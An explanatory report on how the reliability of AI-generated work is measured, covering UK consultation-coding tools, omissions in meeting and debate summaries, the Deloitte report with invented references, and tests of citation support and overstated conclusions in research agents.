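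### Consult and disability benefits

The Incubator for AI's August 2025 evaluation was much larger. In it, 125 reviewers checked how Consult had mapped themes to 87,738 responses from a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on changes to disability benefits and employment support.

Two reviewers separately corrected Consult's labels for 17,000 of these responses. Their corrected labels were identical for 65 percent of the responses, and the F1 between them was 0.710. A single reviewer checked each of the other 70,738 responses and left Consult's labels unchanged for 73 percent of them. The F1 between Consult and the reviewer was 0.816. The Incubator concluded that Consult's labels were more similar to the reviewers' labels than the reviewers' labels were to each other, and that its mapping was at least as good as a human process.

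This conclusion is too strong, because both reviewers in the human baseline started from Consult's labels. Each reviewer would usually agree more with Consult than with the other reviewer, since the two reviewers' labels could differ wherever either of them made a change. If each reviewer independently left 73 percent of responses unchanged, both would leave the same response unchanged only 53 percent of the time (0.73²). Consult could therefore score higher than the baseline simply because its labels were the starting point.

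If Consult had made many obvious mistakes, both reviewers would have made the same corrections and agreed with each other more than with Consult. The result is some evidence that obvious mistakes were uncommon, but it doesn't show that Consult does as well as a person who codes the responses from scratch.

The same evaluation separately tested Consult on responses from a campaign run through an outside website. When two reviewers checked each response, Consult's F1 was about 0.46 with one and 0.42 with the other, slightly below the reviewers' score of about 0.48 with each other. In the next round, with a single reviewer per response, Consult's F1 was about 0.86. The evaluators found this encouraging but did not explain why the score had nearly doubled. In the main test, policy experts gave feedback on the themes between the two rounds, so a revised list may be part of the reason. Scores from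 different rounds are hard to compare, and the two scores in the headline comparison, 0.816 and 0.710, come from different rounds.

An earlier test scored Consult and two policy advisors against a senior advisor's answers, which were treated as correct. The two policy advisors each labeled 200 responses to each of three questions. Consult matched the senior advisor's themes 62 percent of the time, and the policy advisors matched them 70 to 73 percent of the time, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The measure gave no credit for partly correct answers. This small test suggests that Consult's advantage over people may depend on how evaluators set up the comparison.

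Publicity about Consult has made its results look even better. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* covers a review of the water industry with more than 50,000 responses. It reports that Consult "agreed with one or both" of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. But Consult had two chances to match. A tool that agreed with each group 55 percent of the time, independently, would match at least one of them in about 80 percent of cases (1 − 0.45²). The press release's F1 scores are a fairer comparison and show a smaller advantage, with 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult and 0.74 between the groups.

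### Three themes added for every one removed

In the single-review round of the disability benefits test, reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498. The Incubator for AI took this to mean that reviewers "erred more on the side of including themes" than Consult did. On that reading, the difference reflects the reviewers' preference, and a stricter reviewer would have added fewer labels.

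Consult may instead be leaving out themes that are really there. Anchoring makes this more plausible, because accepting a theme takes less effort than noticing that one is missing and finding it in the list. The median review took 19 seconds, and responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words. At a typical reading speed of about four words a second, a reviewer would spend about eight seconds reading such a response and have about as long again to compare it with the themes. Reviewers in a hurry would be more likely to overlook a missing theme than to add one needlessly, so the true number of omissions could be higher than 19,047. However, the evaluators point out that reviewers spent longer on longer responses and on those they changed more.

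The Incubator could help settle this with data it already has, by counting how often both reviewers added the same theme in the 17,000 responses that two people reviewed. If they usually did, Consult probably missed those themes. If one reviewer usually added a theme that the other did not, personal judgment would be the better explanation.

Consult's first test on a live consultation, about the regulation of cosmetic procedures in Scotland, showed a similar imbalance. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers added 1,671 labels and removed 763, with an F1 of 0.76. Reviewers also marked 793 responses as containing a point outside the list of themes, while Consult marked only 47. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added this label, they removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so they had seen a reason where Consult found no clear one. Some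 of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or a way of recording general opposition. But the reviewers later decided that most of the missing points had been on Consult's original, longer list, before it was condensed for them to approve.

### Rankings can stay the same while views disappear

Both teams also ranked themes by how many responses mentioned them and checked whether errors changed the ranking. In the disability benefits test, themes moved by half a place on average. The Incubator argues that officials care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts.

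But a ranking can stay almost the same even if a tool misses many of the responses that raise a rare theme. For one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult assigned the least common theme to 6 responses. Reviewers removed it from one and added it to five others, making 10. Consult had found only half of the responses that raised the theme, yet it ranked last of the ten themes both before and after the corrections. The two most common themes swapped places, although Consult's errors on them were proportionally much smaller.

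Comparing rankings cannot reveal that a theme is missing from the list, because a missing theme has no rank. The disability benefits evaluation's ranking check also excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of responses, because small changes in the count can move a rare theme several places. That makes sense statistically, but when a question has 5,000 responses, it can exclude a point that almost 250 people made.

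Human review doesn't reliably catch a missing rare theme either. The Department for Transport's planning model assumes that every main theme appears in at least 5 percent of responses. In its example, with 15 themes and 5,000 responses, officials should start by reading a random sample of 120. The chance that a theme doesn't appear anywhere in that sample depends on how common it is:

| Share of responses that mention the theme | Chance that 120 random responses all miss it |
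|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 89% |

The driving-test consultation had about 25,600 responses per question, so 1 percent is about 256 people and 0.1 percent about 26. If CAT missed a point that only 26 people made, officials reading 120 responses would probably not notice the omission.

CAT's golden insights are meant to protect such views, and CAT searches every response for them. In the live test, its recall for golden insights was 90 percent, but this was measured against a list that officials approved after reading CAT's suggestions and a sample of responses. Recall was 100 percent for the driving-test consultation, which means only that reviewers added no rare themes of their own. It was also 100 percent for a consultation on ports, where the score is more convincing because the team read all of the roughly 34 responses per question. The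 blind test did not score rare themes separately, so it can't show how many of them CAT missed.

Rare views can matter a great deal in a consultation. If only three residents mention that the high street has the town's only accessible drop-off point, the council still needs to know. People choose whether to respond, so the counts don't measure public opinion, and the department's guidance recommends phrases like "a dominant view was" over exact percentages.

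### What the bias checks covered

In the disability benefits test, Consult's F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a health condition or disability and 0.815 for those who reported none. Reviewers marked about 4.4 percent of responses in both groups as containing a point outside the list, compared with 5.8 percent for people who preferred not to answer the disability question. The reviewers had seen Consult's labels. The evaluators did not test for differences by age, ethnicity or any other characteristic.

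The CAT check was blind and covered more characteristics. It compared mapping accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language, using 3,612 responses to three questions. The differences were at most about 3 percentage points, and accuracy was slightly higher for responses from people of Asian and mixed ethnic backgrounds than for those from white people. But the respondents were all members of an online research panel, and only 11 were 70 or older and only 7 had no formal qualifications. The department acknowledges that the respondents may write more fluently than the general public.

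The CAT check also covered only mapping. A tool could map every theme equally well for all groups and still have omitted a concern specific to one group from the list. Consult's check on points outside the list addresses this for disability, but only on average. A concern shared by a few people with the same rare condition would barely change that average.

### Labels are not a written summary

All these scores measure how well the tools sort responses, not the accuracy of the reports that officials write from the results. The response from the resident who would support closing the high street "if ambulances can still get through" could receive the right labels (emergency access, bus delays and disabled parking) and an F1 of 1, but the labels don't record that the support was conditional. An official who worked only from the counts could write that residents supported the closure and praised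 its effect on emergency access, and the mapping score would not change. Officials are supposed to read responses when they choose quotations for the report, which gives them a chance to notice the condition. Testing whether they do would require checking the claims in the finished report against the original responses.

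## Facts left out of summaries of meetings and policy evaluations

An omission, such as a theme missing from a consultation report, leaves no sentence for a grader to question. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much this hampers LLM judges. They took notes of medical consultations and removed, added or altered one fact in each. A judge succeeded if it scored the changed note below the original, so guessing would work half the time. Across eight versions of the judge, the success rate was 79 to 94 percent for added or altered facts but 50 to 63 percent for omissions.

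Rewording the judges' instructions did not produce a usable test. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. This replaces "is anything missing?" with a series of questions that have definite answers. But the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 37 percent of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6 percent of intact notes.

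In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The two summaries in each pair differed only in whether they included a particular fact. Eight existing kinds of check scored between 0.50 and 0.64 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several of the checks were simplified versions of the published methods.

### Half the facts from a council meeting

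In *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025), Hilke Schellmann, an investigative reporter who teaches at New York University, describes a test of four chatbots on a job that local reporters do every week. A team from that university, the University of Virginia and the records-request site MuckRock had ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro summarize transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York. Newer versions have since replaced the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models tested.

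The team wanted short summaries of about 200 words and long ones of about 500. It wrote three prompts for each length, from a bare request to a list of questions such as who spoke and which items the meeting approved. It ran every prompt five times, so each chatbot wrote 30 summaries per meeting. For comparison, team members wrote their own summaries, which took three to four hours each, compared with about a minute for a chatbot.

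Every chatbot except Gemini wrote better short summaries than the humans did, with more facts and almost no invented ones. The long chatbot summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions, and more invented facts than the short ones. ChatGPT-4o did best overall. Fewer than 1 percent of its facts were wrong or made up, so a test that checked only what it wrote, and not what it left out, would have given it a nearly perfect score.

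"Half the facts" is hard to interpret because the standard was another summary. Suppose a meeting produces 60 facts worth reporting and a 500-word summary has room for 40. If two equally good reporters each picked 40 at random, they would share about 27 (40 × 40 / 60), or 67 percent of the facts in each summary. With these invented numbers, a chatbot that scored 50 percent would be 17 points behind a human reporter. CJR doesn't report how far two human summaries of the same meeting overlapped, how many facts each contained, or how the team decided that two facts matched. The article also gives the lengths the team wanted but not the lengths the chatbots produced, and a chatbot that stopped at 300 words would have left out facts simply because its summary was shorter.

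### Writing the list first

A fact checklist avoids some of these problems because it comes from the source and anyone can inspect it. It works like this:

1. Read the source and write down the facts that a reader should get, one per item. Finish before reading any summary, so that a fluent one can't influence the list.
2. Mark how much each fact matters, using written criteria.
3. Look for each fact in the summary and mark it as captured, partly captured or missing.
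4. Divide the number of captured facts by the number on the list.

Suppose the town council with the crowded high street votes, and a chatbot summarizes the meeting: "The council voted 5 to 4 to close the high street to cars for a trial period. Residents spoke on both sides."

| Fact on the list | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The council voted to close the high street to cars | captured |
| The vote was 5 to 4 | captured |
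| The closure is a six-month trial starting in March | partly |
| Ambulances and buses can still use the street | missing |
| The only accessible drop-off point will move | missing |
| The council will review traffic data before deciding on a permanent closure | missing |

The score depends on what the partly captured fact is worth:

Full credit: 3 / 6 = 50%

Half credit: 2.5 / 6 ≈ 42%

No credit: 2 / 6 ≈ 33%

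Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, give full credit for a fact that is missing some detail and score the lost detail separately. All three work at Cisco, which makes the meeting software Webex. Their test included 34 city council meetings, with about 30 listed facts each. GPT-4.1 mini covered 78 percent of those facts, GPT-5 mini 86 percent and GPT-5.1 90 percent. In a later run, GPT-5.4 covered 85 percent. These scores are much higher than in the test by CJR's team, where summaries covered half the facts, but the two tests used different lists, lengths and rules for partial credit, and nobody summarized the meetings in Cisco's test by hand for comparison.

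Fuller summaries also contained more claims that the judges marked as inaccurate. Across all 114 meetings in the main test, GPT-5.1 missed about one listed fact and made 18 such claims per meeting, while GPT-4.1 mini missed about five and made 12. But GPT-5.1 made more claims overall, so the share marked inaccurate was nearly the same (44 and 43 percent). The judges compared claims with the checklist, not the transcript. They would mark "Residents spoke on both sides" as unsupported even if it were true, because it isn't one of the six facts on the list. For one White House press briefing, Zhong and colleagues found that about 31 of a summary's 48 claims had no match on the list and that none contradicted it. They concluded that the list was less detailed than the summary. To find invented claims, evaluators have to compare the summary with the full source separately.

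### Who decides which facts matter

Models wrote most of the Cisco lists. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each drafted a list, and further steps matched and merged the two drafts. For the council meetings, an average of about 16 items matched fully and about 14 appeared in only one draft. Nearly all of those 14 stayed on the merged list, which made it more complete than either draft, but the two models had disagreed on almost half the items. People reviewed the lists for only 22 of the 114 meetings, all 22 of them private. A list written by models may also favor summaries by similar models, because both could overlook the same things.

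Human summaries aren't a safe standard either. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes by clinicians against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes came from two collections, and in one of them, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts.

Experts can instead agree on what any summary of a certain kind of document should include. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used a 26-item checklist for lawsuits, including the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought, to evaluate 12 models' summaries of 100 American civil rights cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a precision of 67 percent and a recall of 55 percent measured against expert-written summaries, though its prompt listed the checklist items. Models did well on filing dates and badly on rarer, more complicated items such as settlements, which can be the most important facts in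 a case. A fixed checklist also has gaps, since 78 percent of the expert summaries contained facts that fit none of the 26 items.

Past summaries can also help show which facts a new summary should include. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trained a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. The program learned which sentences in a patient's record clinicians tend to include, and it flags such sentences when a model's summary leaves them out. This method takes little work, but the program will also learn to ignore anything that clinicians habitually leave out.

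Written criteria help, whoever makes the list. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how serious it would be to lose each fact, the models agreed little (Cohen's kappa was 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, although part of the rise may come from using a different pair of models and a different set of facts. A rubric for a council meeting might give the top grade to any decision, cost, deadline or exception, so the ambulances in the example would count for more than the exact vote.

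### The middle of long documents

Omissions can also depend on where a fact appears. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches in total. Another model then used each summary to reconstruct what every speaker had said. An automatic score measured how similar in meaning each reconstruction was to the original speech. A speaker left out of the summary would score close to zero.

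For Claude Sonnet 4, the fitted curve falls from about 0.46 for the first speakers to 0.16 for those two thirds of the way through, and recovers only to 0.22 by the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 also favored early speakers. Two small models that anyone can download, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B, favored the last speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 was much more even, declining from 0.50 to 0.40. Speaking order had a stronger effect than the language a politician spoke in.

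Some of this unevenness may be justified, because the people who open a parliamentary debate often present the proposal that everyone else discusses. But all five models summarized the same debates, so the importance of the speakers can't explain why Sonnet 4 neglected later speakers so much more than GPT-5 did.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the bias. Breaking up the task worked better. In the most effective version, the model summarized each speech separately, then summarized all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and finally combined these into one text. Speakers in the middle received more coverage, though with GPT-5 and the Claude models the earliest speakers received slightly less. Dou and colleagues found a similar benefit with lawsuits, where extracting checklist items from one chunk of the documents at a time raised recall by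 28 points over the leading models' ordinary summaries.

Newer models have little trouble finding a fact in the middle of a long text if someone asks for it. Li, Li and colleagues (*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, 2026) gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with more than 20 for GPT-3.5 in earlier research. Letting the DeepSeek models reason at length before answering made their results vary even less by position.

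A summarizer, however, has to decide what to include without a question to guide it, so the results from Li and colleagues don't show that GPT-5.2 would treat every speaker in a debate evenly. They do suggest following up a summary of a long document with specific questions about costs, deadlines, exceptions and dissent, as a precaution.

### Facts lost before the model reads anything

If a fact never reaches the model, changing the prompt can't recover it. Reports usually come as PDFs, which software has to convert to plain text first. The conversion can turn a table into a string of numbers without labels or put a footer in the middle of a sentence.

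The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), a research organization, ran into this problem while building a database of what makes public policies succeed or fail. In *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*, Dzebo and Kappe (2026) report that SEI's AI Reader, a tool based on language models, extracted 81,758 summaries from 2,164 documents (1,533 audits and 631 policy evaluations) covering 116 countries. Each summary is a short statement about one aspect of a policy, such as whether it met its goals or how it involved the public, so one document yields dozens of them.

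Dzebo and Kappe improved the conversion by removing headers, footers and margin text, extracting tables and figures separately with three specialized models, and merging everything back together. The mean number of summaries per document rose from 21 to 35. If all the extra summaries contain new information, the tool had missed 40 percent of what it could find (14 of 35) with the old conversion. Dzebo and Kappe don't report how many of the extra summaries were repetitions, so the true loss could be smaller. They also made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the tables.

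A reliability test can easily miss facts lost when a PDF is converted to text. Suppose a PDF contains 100 important facts, 80 survive the conversion, and the model's summary includes 60 of those. The summary's recall is 60 percent. But if the testers write their checklist from the converted text, they will list only 80 facts and calculate a recall of 75 percent (60 / 80). They need to write the checklist from the original pages, including the tables and charts.

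SEI's figure of approximately 85 percent agreement with human coding is weak evidence about omissions across the whole database. Kappe and Dzebo (2025) measured it in a pilot on four documents, described in *Can AI produce reliable and consistent data analysis?* They ran the AI Reader about ten times on each document and compared its answers with their own. They
revised the prompts during the pilot to suit these four documents, so agreement on new ones could well be lower. Consistency between runs ranged from 69 to 90 percent. The tool sometimes found points that the researchers had missed and sometimes failed to extract relevant information, but a single agreement score doesn't show how often each happened. The researchers saw no invented facts, which they credit partly to prompts that required page references and direct quotations.

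After extraction, a separate program sorts each summary into a category, such as "effective" or "partially effective", and estimates how likely the category is to be right. On test sets of 67 to 102 summaries, it was right 79 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the aspect of policy. The text of the 2026 brief gives an average of 90 percent, but the figures in its table average 85 percent. Summaries with low confidence stay in the database but count for less in a document's overall score. The program changes a top-category label to "No Data" if its confidence is too low. Summaries of fewer than 20 words can't get the highest confidence rating.

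Keeping doubtful items is sensible, since deleting them would create new omissions. But the confidence rating applies only to the category, and a passage that the AI Reader never extracted has no rating. "No Data" can mean either that the evaluation didn't discuss the matter or that it did but the program was unsure. Dzebo and Kappe warn that a low document score may reflect a failed policy, incomplete reporting or both. It may also reflect a good result in a table that the software failed to read.

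## Research reports written from many sources

A research agent is a language model that searches for documents by itself and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents under the name "deep research", and OpenScholar does similar work on scientific papers. A report built from 40 web pages is harder to check than a summary of one paper, because the reader can't just open a single source. The links after its sentences also make it look as though someone has already checked it.

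Tests of these reports include three checks, each of which catches errors that the previous one misses: whether each cited work exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the report's conclusions fit the cited evidence as a whole.

### Does the cited work exist?

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the software that automates penalties in the country's welfare system. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and some of the works in the footnotes did not exist.

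Six footnotes, each with page numbers, cited a book about administrative justice in the welfare state that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote. Other footnotes cited a second nonexistent book under Crawford's name and a journal article that Carolyn Adams never wrote. The report also quoted two sentences from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a federal court order that has no such paragraphs. The case number the report gave belongs to an unrelated migration case.

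Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the invented works because they carried colleagues' names. The *Australian Financial Review* then broke the story, as Accounting Times recounts. Government staff had looked at the footnotes before publication without noticing the invented works. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that on July 1 an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links in 11 footnotes. The invented books attributed to Crawford weren't on the list because they were cited without links.

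In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for two "publishing related tasks" shortly before delivering the report. The team used them to shorten an existing summary of the court case, and to complete and format the citations from its source list and draft footnotes. By this account, the invented works came from a step that looks clerical, and no research agent was involved. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the errors and missed others. In a later apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

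The department demanded that Deloitte return the last installment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte did. In a letter from another release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), an official also complained that Deloitte had apologized for badly transcribed references without telling the department that AI had caused the errors. According to Region, a corrected report went online on October 3. Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations throughout.

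Software can do part of this check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected the web addresses that ten models and agents cited in answers to research questions, and tried to load each one. When a page failed to load, they searched the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, for an old copy, which would show that the page had existed and gone offline. If there was no copy from any date, the page had probably never existed.

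The share of addresses that had probably never existed ranged from 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search to 13.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. A few of these may be real pages that the archive never copied. The share was 10.7 percent for the two research agents together, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight ordinary models with web search. The agents' higher share is mostly due to Gemini, which supplied almost three quarters of their addresses. The share for OpenAI's agent was 3.5 percent, lower than for six of the eight ordinary models.

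Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that tests links, and told them to correct their citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an earlier trial, the much smaller GPT-5 nano ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged. For 10 to 20 percent of links, the program could not determine whether the link worked, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

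This makes invented web addresses one of the easier faults to fix. The program would have missed Crawford's book, though, because it had no address to test. For books, court cases and articles without links, someone has to look up each title. Department staff went through the footnotes this way after the scandal and also found smaller errors. For example, the report had garbled and swapped the first names of two real accounting researchers.

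### Does the cited work support the sentence?

On the day the story broke, Deloitte sent the department a list of replacement references. The list replaced the invented book in all six footnotes with one real book chapter that Crawford had co-written. The original footnotes had cited six different page ranges, but the replacement gave no page numbers. The chapter would pass a check for invented references because it exists, but that doesn't show that it supports six sentences written without it.

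Another footnote cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. The journalist said that Deloitte had used the article to justify a modular design for the software, although Carney was arguing against overusing restrictive conditions. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic in nature". A reader would have to read Carney's article to decide who was right.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated that kind of reading for 14 models. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with links. A program split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with the page it cited, and checked whether the page loaded. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A sentence failed if the page contradicted the facts, didn't mention them or left them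 uncertain. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

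The links in GPT-5.4's reports almost always lead to a working page about the right subject, but by this measure, about half the time the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. A quick look at the links would therefore make a report seem better supported than it is. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than their predecessors.

The design probably makes the figures in the last column too low. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the model had written from general knowledge. This lowers the figure more for a model that puts one link at the end of each paragraph than for one that links every sentence. The program also checked each sentence against one page at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail against both.

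There are also reasons to treat the figures as approximate. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with the judge. They describe a set of 130 questions, yet for each of the 14 models, the share of questions for which it produced a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth. That suggests the main results are based on about 30 questions per model.

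In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited how many tool calls (searches and similar steps) two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 calls to 10 and then 150, the share of citations that the cited pages supported fell from 79 percent to 46 and then 17 percent for GPT-5.4, and from 80 percent to 74 and then 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages at every limit.

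The paper attributes the decline to information overload, meaning that a model combining many pages confuses facts from different ones. That may be right, but a model that can search only twice will also write a shorter report with simpler claims, which are easier to support. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to hold the claims fixed and vary the number of pages. The paper also omits the number of citations behind each percentage, and a report based on two searches may have had very few.

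#### A wrong link or no evidence at all

A sentence can fail this kind of test because the evidence is on another page that the report cites elsewhere, or because no cited page contains it. An editor could repair the first fault by moving a link. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tell the two apart by comparing every statement with every source in the report's list. Suppose a report on the town's closed high street makes four statements and lists three sources:

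| Statement | Source cited | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic fell | A | A and B |
| Shop takings rose | B | C |
| Most residents want the closure to stay | C | none |
| The trial lasted six months | none | A |

Accurate citations = 1 / 3 ≈ 33%

Unsupported statements = 1 / 4 = 25%

The statement about shop takings links to the wrong source, and no evidence supports the statement about residents' wishes. The last statement is supported but has no link, so a test that checks only citations would not cover it.

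Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public search engines and research agents and reported the results as of August 27, 2025. Leading questions on disputed topics, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, made up 168 of them. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135. An answer to a leading question counted as one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against.

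| Research agent | Accurate citations | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

GPT-5 Deep Research did much better than the others. Some of the remaining figures are hard to make sense of. Perplexity's answers averaged 30 statements and about six citations, of which 58 percent, or three or four per answer, were accurate. Yet 97.5 percent of the statements that the judge considered relevant to the question, about seven per answer, counted as unsupported. Most of the accurate citations must therefore have been attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The 97.5 percent depends heavily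 on those judgments of relevance, and it doesn't mean that nearly everything in Perplexity's reports was made up. For Gemini, the paper's text gives a citation accuracy of 40.3 percent, ten points lower than the figure in its table.

The judge was only moderately reliable. On 100 statements that people also checked, its decisions correlated with theirs at 0.62. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues add that they treat the results as descriptive, not as ground truth.

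A sentence can be false even if the cited page supports it, because the page itself may be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, and to the reliability of the source. It describes tests that each cover part of this chain.

### Does the conclusion match the evidence as a whole?

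A citation check can't detect the fault in the one-sided answers, because a report can argue for one side of a dispute and still cite a supporting page for every sentence. Suppose a report cites three trials of balance training. One found fewer falls among people who had fallen before, another found fewer falls when a therapist supervised the exercises, and the third found no effect in care homes. The report describes each trial correctly and then concludes, with links to the first two, that balance training prevents falls in older people. A check of those two links would find trials that support the conclusion, at least in part, but would miss the third trial, which limits it.

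*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this fault smoothing. A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, and some of that evidence supports at least part of the conclusion, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence allows. This resembles the overgeneralization found in summaries of single papers, but when a report draws on many sources, the limit it omits may be in a document it cites for something else.

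Their measure, SmoothScore, uses language models for each of five steps:

1. Extract the report's main conclusions, keeping the confidence, scope and qualifications with which the report states them. This yields about six or seven claims per report.
2. Compare each claim with every document the report cites. A "support agent" collects passages that back the claim. A "skeptic agent" separately looks for passages that limit or contradict it, or that show an alternative working well. Both save the exact quotation and rate its strength.
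3. List the aspects of the claim that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance, and merge duplicates.
4. Sort the passages by aspect, so that evidence for and against the same point ends up together.
5. Have a judge score the claim from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no smoothing, 3 or more means material smoothing, and 4 or more means severe smoothing. A 5 can also mean that the claim has no support at all.

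Two documents can disagree on one aspect of a claim and agree on the rest. Counting the documents for and against the claim would be simpler, but it would miss this partial disagreement. In one of the published examples, an agent had to say which of two designs for image-generating models was more promising. It chose the one that predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words, over diffusion, which starts from noise and gradually cleans it up.

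The support agent found that people rated Emu3, a model of the first kind, above the diffusion model SDXL. The skeptic agent found a table in the same paper in which Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test. Another cited paper showed that a hybrid of the two designs performed competitively. Sorting by aspect puts all three results under "performance", where the judge can see that the evidence is mixed. A citation check would have ended with the Emu3 paper and passed the claim, because the paper does support it.

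### Results for seven systems

In a paper published in October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues tested four models with web search (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5), Google's Gemini Deep Research, and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The questions came from four existing collections. The table shows the percentage of claims that scored 3 or more.

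| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 32 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 45 | 52 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 46 | 54 | 58 |
| QUEST | 55 | 64 | 68 | 73 |
| DR Tulu | 61 | 68 | 59 | 62 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93 | 90 | 85 | 92 |

Even the best systems materially smoothed almost a quarter of their conclusions, and Gemini did so with nearly all of its own. Gemini's smoothing was severe, scoring 4 or 5, in 23 to 35 percent of its conclusions, compared with 1 to 4 percent for Luna and Sol. The two Claude models rarely scored that high, but many of their claims scored a 3.

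ResearcherBench contributed 65 questions, more than the other three collections combined (25, 18 and 17). The published examples come mostly from machine learning, with some mathematics. Nobody has yet run SmoothScore on a large set of policy questions, where the evidence conflicts at least as often.

The researchers describe three patterns. One is "unsupported composition", in which an agent combines separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report named three techniques for making a large model cheaper to run and stated that using them together "ensures" that the model can keep its full size without becoming much slower. The cited papers showed that each technique can save computation in some settings, but none tested all three together. Each technique also adds work of its own, so the savings might not add up. The judge scored the claim 3. A policy report would make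 the same mistake if it claimed that three programs that each cut unemployment a little would together cut it by the sum of their effects.

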